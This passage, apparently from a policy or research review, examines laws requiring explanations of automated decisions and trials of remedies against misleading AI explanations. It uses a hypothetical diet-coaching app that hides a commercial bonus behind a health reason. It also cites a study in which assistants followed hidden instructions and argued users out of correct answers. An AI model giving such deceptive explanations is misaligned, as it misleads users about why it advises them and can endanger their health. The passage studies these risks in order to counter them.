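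This remedy is slow, though, and depends on someone complaining. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had not explained CK's score properly, but the CJEU did not rule until more than five years later. Most people who lose a €10 phone contract would not pursue a case that long.

The case does not prove that the agency intended to mislead CK. The agency had argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold further details, and the CJEU left the Vienna court to establish the facts. The CJEU considered the possibility that the agency never gave CK the profile it had produced for the phone company.

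The right covers only decisions that are fully automated and have significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, this applies if another company, such as a lender or phone company, "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. The court rejected the argument that the agency merely calculates the score and the other company makes the decision.

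### Explaining ads and feeds in the EU

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act is the EU rule most relevant to Facebook's ad explanations. Platforms must let users find out, directly from the ad, the main parameters used to decide who would see it and, where possible, how to change them. The word "used" implies that the explanation must be true, but "main" leaves the platform some choice over what to include.

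An explanation that gave only the most common of three targeting attributes would be hard to defend under this rule, because the rarest one might have narrowed the audience most. Telling a user that she saw an ad because she is an adult in the United States would be just as hard to defend if an AI model had selected her from millions of other adults there. Neither Facebook study tests compliance with the Act, because the 2018 study came before it and the 2024 study covered ads aimed at people in the United States.

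Article 27 requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and why some matter more than others. Platforms must also tell users about any options they have for changing these parameters.

Article 27 requires what CERRE calls a "global" explanation, which describes a whole system. TikTok goes further by also giving "local" explanations, which give the reasons for one result, such as a recommended video. TikTok could therefore describe its system accurately in its terms and still tell someone who has never commented that it recommended a video because of her comments. Users are much more likely to see the false reason, because it appears alongside the video and few people read the terms.

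### High-risk decisions under the AI Act

In 2023, CERRE criticised the proposed AI Act for containing no specific requirement for local explanations. Article 86 of the final Act includes one, which covers decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or sort job applications. A person can ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she thinks it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

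Article 86 can apply when a human makes the final decision, which fills a gap in the GDPR. Suppose an employer's software ranks applicants and a manager rejects everyone in the bottom half after a quick look at their files. The employer could argue that the decision was not fully automated, but it would still have to explain what part the software played.

The duty to be faithful is less explicit than in the CK case. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer might comply by saying that the software's ranking counted heavily and that the manager was looking for more experience. This could be true without revealing why the software ranked the applicant so low. The employer may not know why, because the duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, and another company often built it. Courts will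 have to decide whether "main elements" includes the reasons for the software's output.

The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 of the Act relies on the same category of systems, so it may be of little practical use to people until those duties apply.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons, either immediately or on request. According to the official interpretation of the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A lender that uses a credit score may not leave out any principal reason for the refusal.

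These rules are stricter about truth than about usefulness. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had lived at her address too briefly or how long would have been enough. The applicant learns one of the real factors but may not know what to do about it.

The lender also has some choice over which factors count as principal reasons, because the official interpretation accepts several methods of selecting them. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Another compares them with the average among all applicants. As with Shapley values, the choice of baseline can change the explanation.

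Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for her payment history and 12 for her employment.

| Comparison group | Average for payment history | Average for employment | Her largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 18 | 14 | Payment history, 8 points |
| All applicants | 12 | 19 | Employment, 7 points |

Either reason would be accurate. Lenders usually give several reasons, so both factors might appear on the notice anyway. The choice of method matters more when a model uses dozens of factors and only a few fit on the notice.

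Federal guidance on how these rules apply to complex models has changed, but the Act itself requires specific reasons, so a regulator cannot remove that duty by withdrawing guidance.

### What the coaching app would have to explain

The coaching app would probably fall outside all five duties. It does not refuse anyone credit, and it does not make a significant decision about its user, who chooses what to eat. A diet app is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The Digital Services Act's rules for online platforms cover services that share their users' content with the public, but this app ranks the provider's own meal plans.

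These laws mostly apply when an organisation makes a decision about someone, or when a platform chooses which ads and posts to show them. The coaching app instead persuades the user to make the decision herself. Consumer law may forbid the app's provider from misleading her about the partner's meal kits, but none of the five duties would entitle her to ask why the low-carbohydrate plan came first.

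## Trials of remedies

A remedy for misleading explanations should help people reject wrong advice without making them reject good advice. Researchers have tried changing what the explanation shows, making users think before they accept it, and changing how the system responds to users. These approaches roughly match the three sources of false belief that Carli and colleagues identify: programming, psychology and interaction. In most of the trials, the system's mistakes were unintentional and nobody tried to bypass the remedy. A provider that wants to mislead its users would often control the remedy as well.

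### Changing what the explanation shows

#### Links to sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult two-choice questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

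| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often preferred the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

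Whether to show an explanation next to the links depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved as they did in this experiment, links alone would produce more correct answers than links with an explanation when the AI was right less than about 57 per cent of the time. Above that accuracy, adding the explanation would produce more. The provider of a more accurate AI could therefore defend its explanations on the grounds that they increased correct answers overall, even though they led users to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

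Most of the 308 people (189) never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for people who had links but ignored them. The people who clicked may also have been more careful in general.

Links also made people more confident. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people's average confidence in their own final answer was 4.92 out of 7 without links and 5.43 with them. Some of this extra confidence was justified, since more people got the answer right when they had links, but about two-thirds of the people with links were still wrong.

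The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that useless links could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Even a good link can support a misleading explanation. The coaching app could link to a sound study showing that low-carbohydrate dinners lower evening glucose, and its user would still not learn about the partner's bonus. She might also mistake the study for the reason for the ranking. In a preliminary study with 16 people, nine thought ChatGPT's responses at least partly explained how it had reached its answers, and one of those nine regarded the citation itself as an explanation.

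Contradictions in an explanation can also make users less likely to accept a wrong answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted these answers 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions occurred only on certain questions, so the questions may account for some of the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions, but a provider trying to deceive people could use the same software to remove them.

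#### Evidence and stated certainty

People may ignore links because following them takes effort. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants each judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two documents that the model had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict. Another read why the model was more or less certain, for example because the documents contradicted each other. A third read only a sentence restating the verdict and percentage.

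Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and all but three people opened at least one document. Participants could either use the AI's verdict or ask for more research, and they used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. People used 32 per cent of the wrong verdicts when they read about the model's uncertainty, 39 per cent when they read reasons for the verdict and 36 per cent when they read neither. Since every group had the documents, the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped. Asking for more research also had no downside for participants, which probably made them more cautious than they would be in ordinary life.

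Explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking. People given no explanation opened all the documents 83 per cent of the time, compared with 55 to 57 per cent for people given one. This saves effort if the explanation summarises the evidence fairly, but a dishonest provider could use an explanation to discourage users from reading documents that contradict it.

Participants used the system's verdict 63 per cent of the time when its stated certainty was above 50 per cent and 47 per cent of the time when it was below. But Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether the verdict was right. People were therefore responding to an uninformative number, and a provider could probably get them to accept more verdicts by inflating it. Displaying certainty protects users only if someone checks that it matches how often the system is right.

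A provider can also choose which documents to show. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants complained that they could not judge the evidence without knowing its source, and some took statistics as a sign of quality. The coaching app could exploit this by showing two documents full of figures about evening glucose and none about insulin.

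Sun, whose thesis includes this experiment, argues that no single form of explanation suits every task. This seems right, but it does not imply that users should see several forms at once. Warren and colleagues showed each participant only one form, and the people interviewed about credit card scores tended to use extra explanations to confirm what they already thought.

#### Fixing the method in advance

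A rule that made providers choose their explanation method before seeing a user's case would prevent them from looking for a convenient explanation afterwards. CERRE recommends that European standards bodies develop a common framework for meaningful explanations, which could include such a rule. There seems to be no trial of one yet.

Suppose a regulator required coaching apps to name whichever input added most to a plan's score. The hidden-bonus app would have to name the partner, which added 0.18, instead of the user's glucose, which added 0.12. But the provider could split the bonus into 0.09 for having a kit available and 0.09 for fast delivery. Glucose would then be the largest single input, and the app could name it again without breaking the rule.

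To prevent this, the regulator would also have to specify how the provider groups its inputs, which baseline it uses and which output it explains. The provider could still choose among equally accurate models. If the provider instead picks one method for all users, it can't tailor the choice to each user, but it can pick the method that hides the most on average.

A strict rule also has a drawback for honest providers, because the largest input may not be the one a user most needs to know about. Researchers could test such rules by asking teams to follow them while hiding a known influence, then recording how often users still discover it.

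### Making users think first

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts a person's quick judgement to make her think more carefully. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three versions on a task that resembles choosing a meal plan. It analysed results from 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered advice and an explanation, and identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

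In one version, people chose before they saw the advice and could then change their choice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. The researchers compared these versions with ordinary designs that showed the advice and explanation immediately, and with no AI at all. The table covers the meals for which the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

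| Design | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |

Bad advice did a lot of damage, and cognitive forcing undid slightly less than half of it. The three versions of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether deciding first works better than waiting. Adding a confidence figure to the ordinary design when the AI was unsure made no significant difference.

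Cognitive forcing did not make people more accurate overall. They picked the right ingredient for 57 per cent of meals with it and 56 per cent with the ordinary designs. Since a quarter of the AI's choices were wrong, these figures imply that when the AI was right, people were slightly less accurate with cognitive forcing (about 67 per cent, compared with 72). That trade-off may be worthwhile if following bad advice is much more harmful than ignoring good advice, as it could be for someone who injects insulin.

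People rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex than the other designs (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use the system often, though these differences were not significant. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A provider that chose its design by user satisfaction might therefore reject the one that protected users best.

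The researchers also divided participants by how much they enjoyed demanding thought, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. Among those who enjoyed it more, cognitive forcing lowered trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and the wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44. It had no significant effect on the other group's ratings. This is a little surprising, since one might expect people who enjoy thinking to mind the extra work less.

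The researchers worry that cognitive forcing could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and those who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2 to 11 per cent in the first group and from 3 to 6 per cent in the second. Only the first increase was statistically significant. But the share who chose the right ingredient, whatever replacement they picked, rose by similar amounts, from 8 to 29 per cent in the first group and from 9 to 26 per cent in the second. The evidence for an unequal benefit therefore depends on the harder measure, and a significant gain in only one group does not prove that the gains differed.

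In this experiment, the AI made mistakes about something people could see in a photograph. A persuasive provider is a harder test of having users decide first. The students in Jones and colleagues' study also answered every question alone first, yet the assistant still talked many of them out of correct answers.

If the coaching app's user had to choose a plan before seeing its advice, she might pick the balanced one and then wonder why the app recommended a different one. The app's explanation would be about her evening glucose. Choosing first would have made her think harder about dinner, but she would know no more about the contract.

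#### Questions instead of statements

Some of the researchers who later studied deceptive explanations of headlines had first tried turning explanations into questions. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether the reasoning in socially divisive statements was logically valid. An AI gave some of them a verdict with a reason. It gave others the relevant information as a question, so they had to draw the conclusion themselves.

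People recognised flawed reasoning significantly better with the questions than with no help. They also did better than people who got explanations from a system that was always right. According to MIT Media Lab's description of the project, the questions also made people more inclined to check information against other sources.

Questions suit this task because a reader can find a logical flaw in the statement itself. A question is less useful to someone who lacks the facts to answer it. The coaching app could ask, "What could happen if you ate fewer carbohydrates but took your usual insulin?" A user who knows about low blood sugar would probably remember the danger, but one who doesn't would need a plain warning.

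A comparison with an AI that is always right also cannot show whether questions protect people from a system that is wrong. A dishonest provider could ask leading questions, such as "Have you noticed how high your evening glucose has been?" The user may then hold the provider's preferred conclusion more firmly because she reached it herself. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, an assistant's questions about people's preferences made them less likely to notice errors on the subjects it had asked about. Those questions collected information and did not challenge anyone's reasoning, so a provider cannot assume that every question will make users think.

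Microsoft's design guidance *AI-framed questioning* recommends the technique but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire. It advises developers to test these measures with the system's actual users.

A tool from someone other than the provider would avoid some of these problems. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a browser extension that uses a language model to find fallacies in online text and suggests searches to the reader. In a trial with 18 people, users paid more attention to comments in an online forum but also became more cynical about them. The model detected fallacies with an average accuracy of 84 per cent, so it would sometimes raise doubts about sound arguments. It would also be unlikely to flag the coaching app's sentence, which misleads by omission and contains no obvious fallacy.

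#### Arguments on both sides

In another proposal, called *evaluative AI*, the system shows the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. Warren and colleagues discussed this idea but did not test it.

Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam answers is a partial test of evaluative AI. Arguments for and against the AI's answer helped people judge it without making them more likely to accept it. But the groups were small, and the arguments concerned a single answer, whereas evaluative AI would compare several options without endorsing any.

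The arguments against a recommendation would also have to include the serious ones. The coaching app could warn its user that she might miss bread on the low-carbohydrate plan without mentioning the risk of low blood sugar. She might then trust the explanation more because it looked balanced. A fair test would let a provider with an interest in one option write the arguments for both sides, then measure whether users learned about the most serious objection.

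### Changing the interaction

#### Responding to what the user thinks

Carli and colleagues prefer explanations that respond to the user's own doubts, not to a profile of her, partly because they think this could help guarantee that the system's reasons are genuine and free of other interests.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports the nearest trial, with 628 participants. The system predicted what a person would probably choose, then explained how the AI's choice differed from the predicted one. These explanations improved participants' ability to make decisions on their own, compared with explanations that only justified the AI's choice. Decisions made with the AI's help were no less accurate.

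This supports the idea that an explanation should address a person's own reasoning. But the system predicted the person's view instead of waiting for her to object, which differs slightly from what Carli and colleagues propose. A dishonest provider could use the same prediction to find the misconception that would most help its sales.

A system can adapt to everything a user says and still hide the reason for its advice. Jones and colleagues' assistants answered people's objections while following a hidden instruction, so it seems too optimistic to expect that a responsive explanation will also be sincere.

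#### Separate explanations, with the gravest information first

Carli and colleagues also propose giving each recommendation its own explanation, linked to a specific purpose. When a system explains several recommendations together, users may miss the risks of one of them, and harm is harder to trace to its cause. Suppose the coaching app recommends a short walk, a low-carbohydrate dinner and the partner's meal kit, all "to steady your evening glucose". If each had its own explanation, the one for the kit would have to include a reason to buy it when she could cook the same dinner herself.

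The most important information should come first, because people pay less attention as they read on. Carli and colleagues give priority to anything that could affect the user's safety, freedom of choice or finances. They suggest a human rights impact assessment to decide which rights are at stake and how to order the explanations. The app might begin with "If you inject insulin, check your dose before you cut carbohydrates", then mention the partner before discussing her glucose.

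These two proposals can conflict, because three separate explanations take longer to read than one, and a user may stop before reaching the third. A provider could also follow both proposals and still mislead the user, for instance by opening with a trivial warning about food allergies.

Carli and colleagues support these two proposals with arguments from psychology and law, but none of the trials described here tests either proposal with AI explanations. Researchers could easily test the effect of order by showing insulin users the same three sentences in different orders and asking them to estimate their risk of low blood sugar. To test separate explanations, they could compare one combined explanation with three short ones and ask users what each recommendation was for and who benefited from it.

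It is harder to test whether a remedy preserves the "paternity" of a choice, meaning that the choice is really the user's own. Researchers could ask users why they followed a plan and whether the reasons felt like their own. But a user who didn't know about the hidden bonus might sincerely answer that she chose the plan for her health. To find out whether the choice was really hers, the researchers would have to tell her about the bonus and see whether she changed her mind.

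#### Judging techniques and making systems safe

Carli and colleagues propose that regulators judge techniques as well as effects. A provider that used a manipulative technique would have to correct the system and compensate the victim, whatever the consequences were. This is better suited to dealing with a dishonest provider than most of the other remedies, because it does not depend on users noticing anything. But an inspector would need to see the scoring model and the records of how the provider chose its wording, since the app's sentence alone looks harmless.

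Researchers could test whether inspectors can reliably detect hidden commercial influence in an app. They could build several versions of the app, some with the influence, and give inspectors different amounts of access. They could then measure how often inspectors found the influence, how often they reported influence in a version that had none, and how much they agreed with one another.

Carli and colleagues also argue that developers should make a system safe before they work on sophisticated explanations. They see an explanation as a way for users to check that a system works properly, not as a way to fix one that doesn't. The coaching app could, for example, withhold the low-carbohydrate plan from anyone who injects insulin until she confirms that she has discussed her dose with a doctor. This would partly protect even a user who misunderstood everything the app told her, though she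 could still falsely confirm that she had spoken to a doctor.
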